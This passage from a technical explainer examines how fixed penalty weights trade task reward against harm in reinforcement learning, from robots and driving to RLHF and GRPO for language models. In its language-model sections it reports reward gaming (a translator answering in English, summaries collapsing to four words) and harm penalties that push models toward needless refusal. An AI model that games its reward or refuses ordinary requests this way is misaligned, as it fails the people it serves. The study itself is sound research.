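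On pattern creation with spawners, the penalised agent earned 111% as much reward as the unpenalised agent and caused 39% as many side effects. Agents trained with the simple penalty on changed cells usually earned no reward there, so changing the measure of harm made far more difference than any change in λ. The method did less well elsewhere, cutting side effects by only a quarter on a pattern-removal task and earning less reward than the unpenalised agent on levels with more green cells.

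The 111% also means that training did not find the best policy for the unpenalised agent. That agent's reward contained only the task, so with the best policy no other agent could have earned more. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty helped the agent to learn, and they note that safety and performance may conflict for optimal policies but not for learned ones. This makes it harder to judge the shape of a curve from trained agents, because even the end with no penalty may be in the wrong place.

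### Fixed penalties on simulated robots

Constrained methods set a limit on harm and adjust the penalty weight automatically. Researchers who develop them often compare them with fixed penalties. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) makes this comparison with a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. The robot earned reward for running in a wide circle, but part of the circle was outside a safe region, and leaving that region counted as harm.

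The robot was trained with fixed penalties of 1, 5 and 50. At 1, it collected a lot of reward but incurred huge costs. At 5, it kept its costs low but never learned to earn reward. The paper's constrained method earned reward while staying close to the cost limit, so a compromise was possible.

This could be an inward bend, with a switching weight between 1 and 5, or the agent at 5 may have failed to learn. Nobody tried a weight between those two. In another of the paper's experiments, which adjusted the weight automatically during training, Ant stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run at around iteration 350, and then its costs spiked. With the weight fixed at 5, training may have settled on a cautious policy before the robot learned to run. Scoring the constrained method's policy with the λ = 5 reward would show whether training was at fault.

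Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained six simulated robots to move while limiting the average torque in their motors to 25% of the maximum, to make the motors last longer. They compared four fixed penalties with their own method, which adjusts the weight. The table covers four of the robots, and each cell gives the torque, then the reward.

| λ | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Swimmer | Humanoid |
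|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8%, 2,990 | 31.5%, 2,611 | 30.4%, 94 | 28.6%, 617 |
| 0.00001 | 40.8%, 2,462 | 31.4%, 1,768 | 37.4%, 65 | 28.1%, 617 |
| 0.1 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 15.7%, 866 | 32.8%, 17 | 28.5%, 1,152 |
| 100 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 14.3%, 329 | 2.4%, 12 | 30.5%, 119 |
| Adjusted | 26.7%, 1,547 | 26.0%, 1,139 | 24.0%, 73 | 24.3%, 606 |

HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, runs at full strength at λ = 0.00001 and doesn't get anywhere at λ = 0.1. Unless the code rescaled the rewards, this apparent flip from one end of the curve to the other was a training failure, not the right response to the penalty. A run lasts 1,000 steps, so if the penalty uses the same units as the table, the running robot would lose only 0.1 × 0.378 × 1,000 ≈ 38 points at λ = 0.1. It would still score about 2,950, while the robot that training produced scored about −14.

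Tessler and colleagues similarly think that a large penalty can outweigh the task reward early in training, so that the robot quickly settles into a poor policy. Freitag and colleagues' experiments with robot arms support this, since the agents that learned the task first ended with a higher weighted reward. Tessler and colleagues also note that the same λ can have very different effects on robots whose rewards are on different scales.

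The other robots' results are also hard to explain if training found the best policy at every weight. In that case, as shown earlier, raising λ couldn't increase the penalised quantity. Yet torque for four of the six robots rose by two percentage points or more at some point as λ increased. Humanoid used its highest torque at the highest penalty, and it earned almost twice as much reward at λ = 0.1 as with no penalty.

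For Hopper, a one-legged robot, training at a fixed weight did produce a compromise. At λ = 0.1, it earned a reward of 866 at 15.7% torque, above the 515 given by a straight line between its results at λ = 0 and λ = 100. The method that adjusts the weight did worse by this standard, earning 1,139 at 26% torque, where the line gives about 1,880. For HalfCheetah, the adjusted result of 1,547 is too close to the line's 1,603 to show whether the curve bends in either direction.

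### The same robot with different weights

ICLR Blogposts' *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* repeated the HalfCheetah experiment with almost the same settings but a different implementation of the learning algorithm. This time the robot still earned about 1,500 at λ = 1, with an average torque of 0.39. At λ = 10 and λ = 100 it applied no torque and did not move.

A motionless HalfCheetah was most likely a sensible response to a very high penalty weight in the reproduction, but a training failure in the original experiment. The walking robot scores about 1,500 − 390λ, which is 1,110 at λ = 1 and −2,400 at λ = 10. A robot that uses no torque and stays still scores about 0, so the two tie at λ ≈ 3.8. Even the best runner in the original experiment, with a reward of 2,990 at 37.8% torque, would score below zero at λ = 10.

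The usable weights also changed between the two versions, although the robot and the task were the same. A weight of 0.1 was too high in the original, while 1 was usable in the reproduction. ICLR Blogposts suggest that the new implementation changes the policy less at each update, which weakens the penalty's effect. A designer who copies a weight from a published experiment can't assume it will have the same effect in different code.

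The same article includes a simpler demonstration in which the middle weights work. A cart has to balance a pole while staying in the left part of its track. At low weights the cart ignores the boundary. At weights of 10 and 100 it moves left and keeps balancing. At 1,000,000 it jerks right so that the pole tips left, then makes no attempt to balance it.

### Searching for several weights at once

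The examples so far have only one penalty. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much harder the search becomes with more. They worked with the video-game company Ubisoft, where designers want computer-controlled characters to behave in particular ways. Their agent had to reach a goal in a small arena while meeting up to three requirements:

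- look at a marker at least 90% of the time
- stay out of lava at least 99% of the time
- avoid running out of energy at least 99% of the time

Each requirement had its own penalty, which was given one of seven weights, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. An agent was trained for 3 million steps on each combination of weights.

| Requirements | Training runs | Agents that met them all and did the task well |
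|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

Looking at the marker hardly interferes with walking to the goal, so agents met that requirement at every weight, and many also did the task well. Lava is often in the way, so with both requirements, most agents either broke a requirement or did badly at the task. The two successful pairs of weights were 0.1 with 2, and 0.25 with 1.

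The three requirements in the third row can be met together. In the same arena, Roy and colleagues later trained an agent that met all three, plus limits on its speed and on its time off the ground, and still reached the goal. Its weights adjusted automatically during training. It is unclear whether any fixed weights would have selected such a policy, because the grid had only seven values per weight and weights that work may lie between the grid points.

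Training is another likely cause, because automatic weights led to the same problem at first. With all five requirements in force, the agent learned to meet them all but never did the task. Roy and colleagues describe this as a trivial behaviour that the agent could hardly leave without breaking a requirement. They solved the problem by adding a sixth requirement, that the agent reach its goal in 99% of runs. While the agent fell short of that rate, the weight on this requirement strengthened the main reward, which gave the agent a reason to break the other requirements temporarily as it learned.

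### The crash rate that a driving reward accepts

An agent can also become extremely reckless because the designer set the penalty for harm too low. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes how to detect this from the reward function alone, before training. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of the reward functions in detail. Nine of the ten had enough information to apply the method.

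The first comparison was between a car that stays parked and one that drives normally until it crashes halfway to its destination. Any acceptable reward should score the parked car higher, but seven of the nine rewards gave the crashing car a higher total because its progress before the crash was worth more than the penalty for crashing.

For a finer test, they asked how often a car could crash before the reward favoured leaving it parked. Suppose a car completes a trip with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. Driving and parking have the same value when

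G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

where G is the total reward for each outcome. At that point the car makes p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash, and it also covers half a trip before the crash itself. The distance per crash is therefore

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip.

In a hypothetical driving task, a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses λ points for a crash. On a 10-kilometre route, a successful trip earns 10 points, a crash halfway earns 5 − λ, and a parked car earns 0. If λ is less than 5, crashing scores higher than parking. Otherwise, driving and parking have the same expected score when p/(1 − p) = (λ − 5)/10, where p is the probability of completing the trip. At that point the car averages λ kilometres per crash, so a designer who chooses λ accepts that crash rate. With λ = 100, a car that averages 101 kilometres per crash scores higher than a parked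 one.

Knox and colleagues compared the results for the nine published rewards with estimated crash rates for human drivers in the United States. Even the strictest reward would favour driving over not driving for a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as they estimated drunk 16- and 17-year-olds do. One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

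These figures describe what the rewards favour, but a trained car might still drive better than its reward requires. For example, if careful driving takes little extra time, even a small penalty may be enough to produce it. The calculation compares driving at a given crash rate with not driving at all, so it doesn't depend on the shape of the tradeoff curve.

Designers may have good reason to set the penalty low. In the example, driving beats parking only when the car covers more than λ kilometres per crash. A beginner that crashes every 2 kilometres does better to park at any weight above 2, while a designer who wants 500,000 kilometres between crashes needs a weight of 500,000. If training starts with that weight, the car may never practise enough to drive that safely. All eight research groups that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards had adjusted them by trial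 and error until the agent behaved acceptably. This process can easily end with a weight so low that driving beats parking even for a car that crashes often.

Knox and colleagues suggest setting the true penalty weight according to the risk that people would accept, then starting training with a smaller weight and raising it as the car improves. The same remedy worked for the legged robots, and here too it treats the car staying parked as a training problem.

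### A penalty that grows near the limit

Many of these experiments are several years old, and newer methods often let the penalty change with the amount of harm. A 2025 example is IP3O, which Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, developed for tasks with a limit on total cost. If x is the estimated cost minus the limit, the penalty is η times

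x, when x is zero or more, and

α(e^(x/α) − 1), when x is below zero.

Above the limit, each extra unit of cost reduces the agent's score by η, as in an ordinary weighted sum. Below the limit, the reduction per extra unit is η × e^(x/α), which shrinks quickly as cost falls. With α = 0.5, it is 37% of η half a unit below the limit, 14% one unit below and 2% two units below. An agent well below the limit gains almost nothing from being more careful, so the penalty gives it little reason to stop working.

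A fixed weight has to fall within the range that selects the desired compromise, if such a range exists. Hazra and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, η only has to be at least as large as the weight that enforces the limit at the best solution. If η is too small, the agent can still gain by going far over the limit. Making η arbitrarily large also has a drawback, because their bound on the worst-case error grows with η.

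Hazra and colleagues tested IP3O on simulated robots with speed limits, on robots that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards, and on vehicles and balls that had to stay within boundaries. The cost limit was 25 in the main tests. Of the methods compared, IP3O had the fewest violations overall on the speed-limit and boundary tasks, and was slightly behind the best on the hazard tasks. Two other methods earned more reward with the Ant and HalfCheetah robots but couldn't keep within the cost limit. Two earlier penalty methods earned less reward on the speed-limit tasks, which Hazra and colleagues attribute to the sharp change in those methods' penalties near the cost limit.

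The method still has a setting, α, that trades reward for safety. With HalfCheetah and Humanoid, α = 0.1 gave higher rewards but frequent violations, α = 0.5 kept the robots within the limit at a reasonable reward, and higher values made little further difference. Hazra and colleagues used α = 0.5 for the speed-limit tasks, 0.1 for the hazards and 1.0 for the boundaries, so a new task would still require some tuning.

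## Language models trained on summed rewards

Developers often want a language model's answers to be helpful, harmless, correct and short, so they train the model on a weighted sum of scores for these qualities. Some of the resulting models lost one quality almost completely, including a translator that stopped translating and a summariser that wrote summaries of about four words. Judging by the numbers, the cause was usually the scale of the scores or what they measured, rather than an inward-bending tradeoff curve.

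### Where the weights enter

Reinforcement learning treats a language model as a randomised policy. The model writes by randomly drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The prompt is the state, and the whole response usually counts as one action, with one reward at the end. The algorithm then makes high-reward responses more likely.

Some scores come from simple rules, such as whether the answer to a maths problem matches the known solution. Others come from a *reward model*, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. If R is this network's score, the usual formula for the probability that people prefer response A to response B is

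1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

A one-point lead means that people should choose response A about 73% of the time. The score therefore measures how reliably people prefer a response, not how much good it does them. When a designer subtracts λ times a harm score from a helpfulness score, λ converts between two such scales, and the designer has no reason to expect λ = 1 to balance them fairly.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trained a separate model for each objective. Annotators compared responses for helpfulness and harm separately. They also labelled each response safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, so that harm scores would be positive for unsafe responses and negative for safe ones. Annotators agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% when they gave a single overall preference. An overall preference also weighs helpfulness against harm,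 but each annotator uses a different, unrecorded weighting.

Most training rewards also include a penalty for moving far from the original model. As in the SURF calculation, the penalty rounds off the corners of the tradeoff curve, so a change that would have been abrupt may instead be steep.

### Seven fixed weights against an adjusted one

Dai and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, on

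reward = helpfulness − λ × harm

with λ fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. They then had GPT-4 compare each model's responses with the original's. At 0.01 and 0.5, and again at 5, 10 and 100, training over-optimised one objective at the expense of the other. At 1 and 2 the improvements were still smaller than those of a model whose λ adjusted automatically during training.

Failures at both ends of such a wide range of weights don't show the curve's shape. Even on the outward-bulging curve S = 1 − T², a weight of 100 leaves the agent doing 0.5% of the task. The results at weights of 1 and 2 are more informative, because on a curve that bent inward all the way, these models would also have ended up at one end or the other.

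As in SafeLife, a result that is worse on both objectives points to failed training or to a mismatch between the training scores and the final measure, here GPT-4's judgement. The adjusted model's lead therefore isn't evidence of an inward bend either.

The plain sum also pushes the model towards refusal. A response with a harm score of −5 gets a higher reward than one with a score of −1, although both are safe, so at a high λ the model is still rewarded for making safe answers safer. With the automatic adjustment, λ shrinks once average harm is within the limit. After three rounds of training with this adjustment, the share of harmful responses to the test prompts had fallen from 53% to 2.5%, and human judges also rated the model as more helpful. The later rounds added new attack prompts, so not all of the improvement can be attributed to the adjusted weight.

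### A fixed penalty that starts at the limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, defend a fixed λ. They object that adjusting the weight guarantees the limit only on average over the course of training, and that nobody can average the policies of a large model. (The monitoring problem raised the same difficulty.) Their reward is

average helpfulness − λ × max(average harm − limit, 0).

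The penalty is zero until average harm passes the limit, so this isn't an ordinary weighted sum.

This follows from comparing the best policy under this reward with the most helpful policy that respects the limit. The policy within the limit incurs no penalty, so the best policy under the reward must be at least as helpful. If helpfulness lies between 0 and R, exceeding the limit can gain at most R, so λ times the excess harm is at most R, and the excess is at most R/λ.

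With this form of penalty, an agent can choose compromises that it would never choose under a weighted sum. Take the inward-bending curve S = (1 − T)² and require S to be at least 0.25. The agent incurs no penalty up to T = 0.5, so its score rises to 0.5. Beyond that point, its best option is T = 1, which scores 1 − 0.25λ. This is below 0.5 whenever λ is above 2, so the agent chooses T = 0.5, a compromise that was not optimal under any weighted sum.

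In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate λ, although their proof needs a very large one to keep the excess close to zero. Human evaluators preferred the resulting model in about 60% of comparisons with existing methods, on both helpfulness and harmlessness. But Pandit and colleagues had also replaced the harm model, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

The new harm model may matter as much as the new formula. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response advises calling a locksmith. Safe RLHF's harm model rated this harmless reply unsafe, with a score of 0.80, while the new one gave it 0.05. A language model trained with the first harm model would learn to avoid certain words, whatever the value of λ.

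### When to answer and when to stay silent

A language model can make an all-or-nothing choice on every prompt and still respond gradually to the weight. Suppose it earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for saying that it doesn't know, and loses λ points for a wrong answer. If its chance of being right is p, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. This is more than zero when

p > λ / (1 + λ).

At λ = 1 the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and at λ = 9 when it is more than 90% likely. As with any fixed weights, it gains nothing by randomising.

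Now suppose the model faces many questions, with its chances of being right spread evenly from 0 to 1:

| λ | Answers when p is above | Right | Wrong | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 21.9% | 3.1% | 75% |
| 9 | 90% | 9.5% | 0.5% | 90% |

The overall tradeoff is a smooth curve that bulges outward. At 12.5% wrong answers, the model gets 37.5% right, compared with 12.5% on the straight line between answering nothing and answering everything. The model stops answering a question once λ exceeds that question's p/(1 − p), so as λ rises, it drops questions one at a time, starting with the hardest.

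This depends on the questions differing in difficulty and on the model being able to tell the easier ones from the harder ones. If the chance of being right is 80% on every question, the model should answer all of them when λ is below 4 and none when λ is above 4. The same happens if difficulty varies but the model can't detect it. With an average chance of 50%, it would answer every question when λ is below 1 and none when λ is above 1. A model that switches abruptly from answering everything to answering nothing may need better estimates of its own accuracy, which a finer search for λ won't provide.

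Refusals work similarly. A harmless question, a borderline one and a request for a weapon have different switching weights, so a single λ can lead the model to answer some and refuse others. This helps explain why fixed weights often work for language models.

A model can balance helpfulness and harm on average and still behave in extreme ways on individual prompts. Suppose the reward is helpfulness minus λ times harm. On a risky question, a full answer scores 10 for helpfulness and 10 for harm, a refusal scores 0 on both, and a careful partial answer scores 4 for helpfulness and 5 for harm. The partial answer beats refusing only if λ is below 0.8, and beats the full answer only if λ is above 1.2. No λ meets both conditions, so no choice of λ makes the model give the partial answer.

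### When one score varies more than the others

Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of responses to each prompt. The algorithm adds up each response's scores, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation of the totals. It then makes responses with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

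With this method, a score that varies more has more influence, even if the designer gives every score the same weight. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) calculates how strongly each score correlates with the final result. For two unrelated scores with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 1/√26 ≈ 0.20 and 5/√26 ≈ 0.98, so the first score has very little influence.

One experiment trained a small Llama model to translate English into Japanese, rewarding it with the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score. Its readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model avoided difficult Japanese words by replying in simple English. When Llama was trained to translate into Chinese, 68.7% of its outputs weren't in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training.

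Ichihara and colleagues fixed this by dividing each score by its own standard deviation before adding the scores. The share of outputs not in Chinese fell to 5.6%, and GPT-4o mini preferred the new model's translations to the original's 72% of the time, compared with 33% for ordinary GRPO. In another test on Japanese, they also prevented the problem by measuring each score's average and spread once before training and using those values throughout. A fixed-weight sum worked well enough once the scores had sensible scales, so the shape of the tradeoff curve can't have been the cause.

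The readability score mistakenly rewarded text in the wrong language. Adding a large penalty for non-Chinese text cut its share to 1.2% with ordinary GRPO, and the two methods then performed almost equally well.

Designers sometimes want one reward to have more influence than another. Ichihara and colleagues also trained models on two conflicting scores, one for general quality and one for keeping to a reference length. Ordinary GRPO raised a Qwen model's quality score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. With the rescaled version, the scores ended at 5.51 and 0.44, almost where they started. They consider this the best outcome when both scores matter, but a designer who cared more about quality would need unequal weights, which they leave to future work.

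### Why a lower weight on length made little difference

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) also rescaled each score separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on maths problems, with 1 point for a correct answer and w points for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. They tried w = 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

Before training, the model solved 55.4% of problems from AIME, a difficult school competition, and went over the length limit in 85.6% of its responses. After GRPO training at w = 1, it solved 50.2% and went over the limit in 2.1% of responses. Lowering w to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong responses by less than half a percentage point. The share clearly rose only when w was lowered to 0.25.

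Liu and colleagues suggest this happens because writing less is easier to learn than solving harder problems, so the model learns it first. Training curves for a smaller model support this account. The length score was nearly perfect after about 100 steps, while correctness dipped and then recovered.

The reward itself suggests a further reason, which works like the abstention example. Suppose the model has a chance q of solving a problem within the limit and a higher chance p if it writes more. A short response earns q + w on average and a long one earns p, so a long response is worthwhile only when

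p − q > w.

At w = 1, exceeding the length limit can't increase the expected reward. At w = 0.5, it does so only if the extra length raises the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. Few problems are likely to reach that threshold, since meeting the limit reduced average accuracy on AIME by only about five points. A perfectly trained model might therefore behave in much the same way at every weight from 0.5 to 1, which would put the useful range below 0.5.

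Liu and colleagues' most effective change was to give the length bonus only for correct answers. A short response then earns (1 + w)q on average, and a long one still earns p. If q is 10% and p is 30%, the long response earns more under the original reward only when w is below 0.2, but under the new reward it earns more whenever w is below 2. With the new reward at w = 1, GRPO's accuracy on AIME rose to 53.3%, with 29.2% of responses over the length limit. Their own algorithm reached 57.7%, with 12.3% over the limit. Lowering w under the new reward steadily increased the share of long responses, as a designer would expect.

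### Accuracy that rises and then falls

In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) studied models that get worse on one objective while improving on others. They compared equal fixed weights with eight existing alternatives and a new method of their own. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, the three objectives were accuracy, clarity and conciseness. They counted a run as showing interference if one objective fell well below its peak while another improved.

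Of 30 runs, covering ten methods on three small models, 19 showed interference, and accuracy was always the objective that got worse. But 18 of those 19 runs used the two Qwen2.5 models. On the newer Qwen3-1.7B, most methods improved all three objectives, and only the fixed weights led to interference. The conflict therefore depends on the model and the training as well as the objectives.

Lu and Jiang also trained one of the Qwen2.5 models on accuracy alone, to check that accuracy wasn't falling for some unrelated reason. Its final accuracy was 0.54, compared with 0.36 when trained on all three objectives with equal weights. In the three-objective runs, the average response shrank from 989 tokens to 113.

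Much of the pressure to write less comes from the conciseness score, which gives a response 1 point if it is shorter than the average response so far in training and 0 otherwise. As the model writes less, the average falls, so the model has to keep shortening its responses to earn the point.

News summaries were the most extreme case. The average summary shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. Coverage, the share of a reference summary that the model's version captured, fell from 0.24 to 0.05. Lu and Jiang measured faithfulness as the share of the model's words that matched the reference, so a few words likely to appear in the reference can score well. Faithfulness rose from 0.16 to 0.79.

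Their new method raises the weight of an objective that seems to be losing out. It increased coverage's share of the total weight from a third to 68%, but coverage still collapsed. They say the weight rose too slowly. However, even with the final weights of 1.57 on coverage, 0.38 on faithfulness and 0.35 on conciseness, the four-token summaries earned about 0.70. The original 44-token summaries would have earned about 0.45, because by then they were too long to get the conciseness point. Since the reward was higher for the four-token summaries, better training would not have prevented the collapse.

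Fixed weights gave more gradual results on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Here the "helpfulness" score was the number of words, up to 150.

| Weights on helpfulness, instructions and conciseness | Helpfulness | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| 0.55, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

Neither objective disappeared as the weights changed, although most of the movement came in the first step.

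Lu and Jiang also showed mathematically that a small training step improves an objective if its score has a positive covariance with the weighted total, meaning that responses with a higher total tend to score higher on that objective. Suppose 10% of a model's responses to a prompt are correct, half are short, and none of the short ones is correct. The variance of correctness is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and its covariance with shortness is 0 − 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.05. If correctness and shortness both have a weight of 1, the covariance between correctness and the total is 0.09 − 0.05 = 0.04, so correctness improves. If shortness has a weight of 2 instead, the covariance is 0.09 − 0.10 = −0.01, so correctness gets worse.

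The rule correctly flagged the helpfulness score on IFEval, which had a negative covariance on about 42% of prompts and fell slightly during training with equal weights. It didn't flag accuracy on MATH-500, where fewer than 1% of prompts had a negative covariance. Lu and Jiang explain that the rule covers a single step and can't predict where a long run will end.

### Claims that the curve bends inward

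Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* that fixed weights can't reach the inward-bending parts of the tradeoff curve, a limitation they take from the theory of weighted sums. They argue that this is especially serious for language models because the relationship between a network's parameters and its scores is so irregular.

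That theory leaves the question open for language models, because an irregular relationship between parameters and scores can still produce an outward-bulging curve of outcomes. Language models also choose their responses at random, and mixing two sets of responses gives average scores between those of the two sets, which removes inward bends in the curve. A real network may be unable to learn every mixture, so its curve could still bend inward, but confirming this would require measurement.

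The experiments show little sign that fixed weights lead to extreme tradeoffs. Lu, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems, with a weight of 0.5, 0.33 or 0.25 on accuracy and the rest divided between conciseness and clarity. Their second method adjusts the weights according to how much training on each objective would improve the others and how much room that objective has left to improve. The table shows averages over the best checkpoints from training with GRPO.

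| Weighting | Accuracy | Tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly accuracy | 0.836 | 831 | 0.948 |
| Balanced | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 |
| Mostly conciseness and clarity | 0.835 | 842 | 0.950 |
| Adjusted | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |

The fixed-weight runs all behaved almost the same way, without flipping between extremes or neglecting an objective. The adjusted run matched or beat all of them on every measure, so they had stopped short of the best policy for their own rewards. In this experiment, adjusting the weights helped the model learn rather than reach a compromise that fixed weights rule out. Adjusting the weights gave limited gains on two other models, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which lost accuracy whenever their responses got shorter.

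Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, cite that paper for the claim about inward bends. They train agents that can run code or search for information to answer questions correctly with few of these tool calls. Training begins with a weighted sum of the two objectives, multiplied by a bonus when the agent finds a new Pareto-optimal outcome. It then switches to ranking the responses in each group, with the Pareto-optimal ones first, and uses the weights only to separate responses of equal rank.

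On MATH-500, the full method answered 80.0% of questions correctly with an average of 0.9 tool calls. Replacing the adjusted weighting with fixed weights of 0.6 and 0.4 lowered accuracy to 79.1% and left tool use unchanged. Removing the ranking had a larger effect, lowering accuracy to 77.0% and raising the average to 1.0 tool calls. The small loss from fixing the weights doesn't suggest that fixed weights missed an important part of the tradeoff curve.

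Li, Qian and colleagues also varied the weights within their full method. With a weight of 0.2 on accuracy, the agent got 71.5% right and used 0.6 tools per question. At 0.4 it got 78.2% right with 0.8 tools, and at 0.8 it got 78.7% right with 1.1 tools. The tradeoff was gradual over most of the range, but because the method includes the ranking stage, these results don't test a plain weighted sum.

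### Drifting to one objective without a sum

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) found similar one-sided behaviour in models that weren't being trained on a reward. They gave two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, simple management tasks written as text. At each step the model read the current state and the full history of its actions and rewards, then replied with one or two numbers. It saw a separate reward for each objective but no total. Each model played each task ten times, for 100 steps each time.

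In one task, the model divides up to 10 units per step between two stocks, which start at 110 and 120. Each stock's reward grows with its logarithm, so each extra unit adds less reward than the last. A separate penalty applies when the stocks are uneven. In another task, the model must keep two independent quantities near their targets as they fluctuate randomly.

The models often acted sensibly for tens of steps, and some runs succeeded from start to finish. In other runs, the model began to maximise one objective and ignore the other, or pushed a quantity far past its target. These failures occurred while the prompts were still well within the length the models could handle.

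An agent that maximised the plain sum of the rewards would have kept the two stocks balanced instead of behaving this way, because the tradeoff curve bulges outward. Putting all 1,000 units into the first stock earns about 232 points over the run, while ending with equal stocks earns about 337. Putting everything into one stock would also incur a penalty of 494 points on the last step alone.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that the models were partly copying their own earlier actions, which filled more and more of the prompt as the run went on. They identified the failures by reading the logs, so their work is better evidence that the drift happens than of how common it is. The models seem to have understood the basic task, since with a single quantity to control, they could wait when no action would help. They often failed to wait when controlling two quantities, although neither affected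 the other.

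## When an extreme outcome is the right one

Suppose the delivery robot's owner earns €5 for each parcel, pays €10 for each broken object and cares about nothing else the robot does. One breakage cancels the earnings from two parcels, so λ = 2. Rush, with 42 parcels and 10 breakages a day, makes €110. Steady, with 24 parcels and 4 breakages, makes €80. An owner who insists on Steady because it looks more balanced makes €30 a day less. If each breakage costs €40 instead, λ is 8, Steady loses €40 a day and the robot should stay parked.

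### The argument for a fixed exchange rate

The general argument has three premises:

1. The designer cares only about the totals of task and harm.
2. One unit of harm always cancels the same amount of task, λ, however much of either there already is.
3. Where chance plays a part, the designer judges a policy by its average totals.

If all three hold, the designer ranks policies by task − λ × harm. The highest-scoring policy is the best one for the designer, even if it lies at the end of the tradeoff curve. The designer also loses nothing when no weight selects a compromise such as Hurried, because nobody with a fixed exchange rate would choose it.

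The owner also has a good reason to use the same exchange rate everywhere. Suppose a robot in one building gives up six parcels to prevent a breakage, while a robot in another building could prevent one more by giving up only two. If the first robot allows one more breakage and the second prevents one more, the owner gets four more parcels with the same number of breakages. The best arrangement might be to park one robot and run the other at full speed. This assumes that a breakage matters equally in both buildings, and the people who work alongside the fast robot may disagree.

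### Testing the fixed rate

The second premise is the easiest to doubt, and a designer can test it. At λ = 4.2, Parked and Rush score the same, so an owner with a fixed exchange rate of 4.2 would be just as happy with a policy halfway between them, with 21 parcels and 5 breakages. If the owner clearly prefers the halfway policy to both Parked and Rush, their exchange rate isn't fixed.

Many owners would fail this test. The people in the building may put up with one breakage a day but ban the robot after ten, and the first few parcels may be urgent medicines while the rest are catalogues. A weighted sum then doesn't match what the owner wants, and a utility that adds less for each extra parcel would fit better.

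A fixed rate can still be a good approximation when the agent affects only a small part of the total. If the owner has 1,000 robots, changing one robot's policy changes the fleet's breakages by at most ten a day, so the value of preventing one more breakage hardly changes. But if every robot runs a copy of the same policy, they all switch at the same weight. The fleet then goes from 42,000 parcels and 10,000 breakages a day to none of either, and the approximation fails.

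### The dispute over "Reward is Enough"

*Reward is Enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) makes the much broader claim that maximising a single reward is enough to produce intelligence. Its example is an agent that earns 1 point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, the agent might learn to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and even build a company. The paper treats multi-objective learning as a special case that a general method based on one reward would cover, for example through weighted combinations of the objectives.

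In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (2022), Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley argued the opposite for AI systems with broad, human-like abilities. They compared the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI that pursues one simple goal at everyone else's expense. They also reversed the argument about generality by pointing out that a method that handles any number of objectives can handle one. Sutton had told them in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

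Their main technical objection, covered in earlier sections, is that some policies aren't optimal under any weights. They add that suitable weights can be hard to find even when they exist. In their own work on side effects, tuning a single-objective agent to behave safely sometimes took much more time and effort than tuning a multi-objective one.

This is a problem for weighted sums, but a scalar reward can take other forms. If the designer can score every complete run with a formula, even a nonlinear one, the agent can receive that score as its only reward. Vamplew and colleagues describe how this would work for a designer who wants to maximise one objective while keeping another above a threshold. Something outside the agent keeps the running totals, and the agent receives zero reward until the end of the run, when it receives the full score.

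They object that such rare rewards make learning slow, although they accept that this doesn't contradict *Reward is Enough*, which makes no claim about efficiency. The designer can also reduce the problem by giving the agent the *change* in the score at every step. Without discounting, these changes add up to the same total.

### When the agent has to remember

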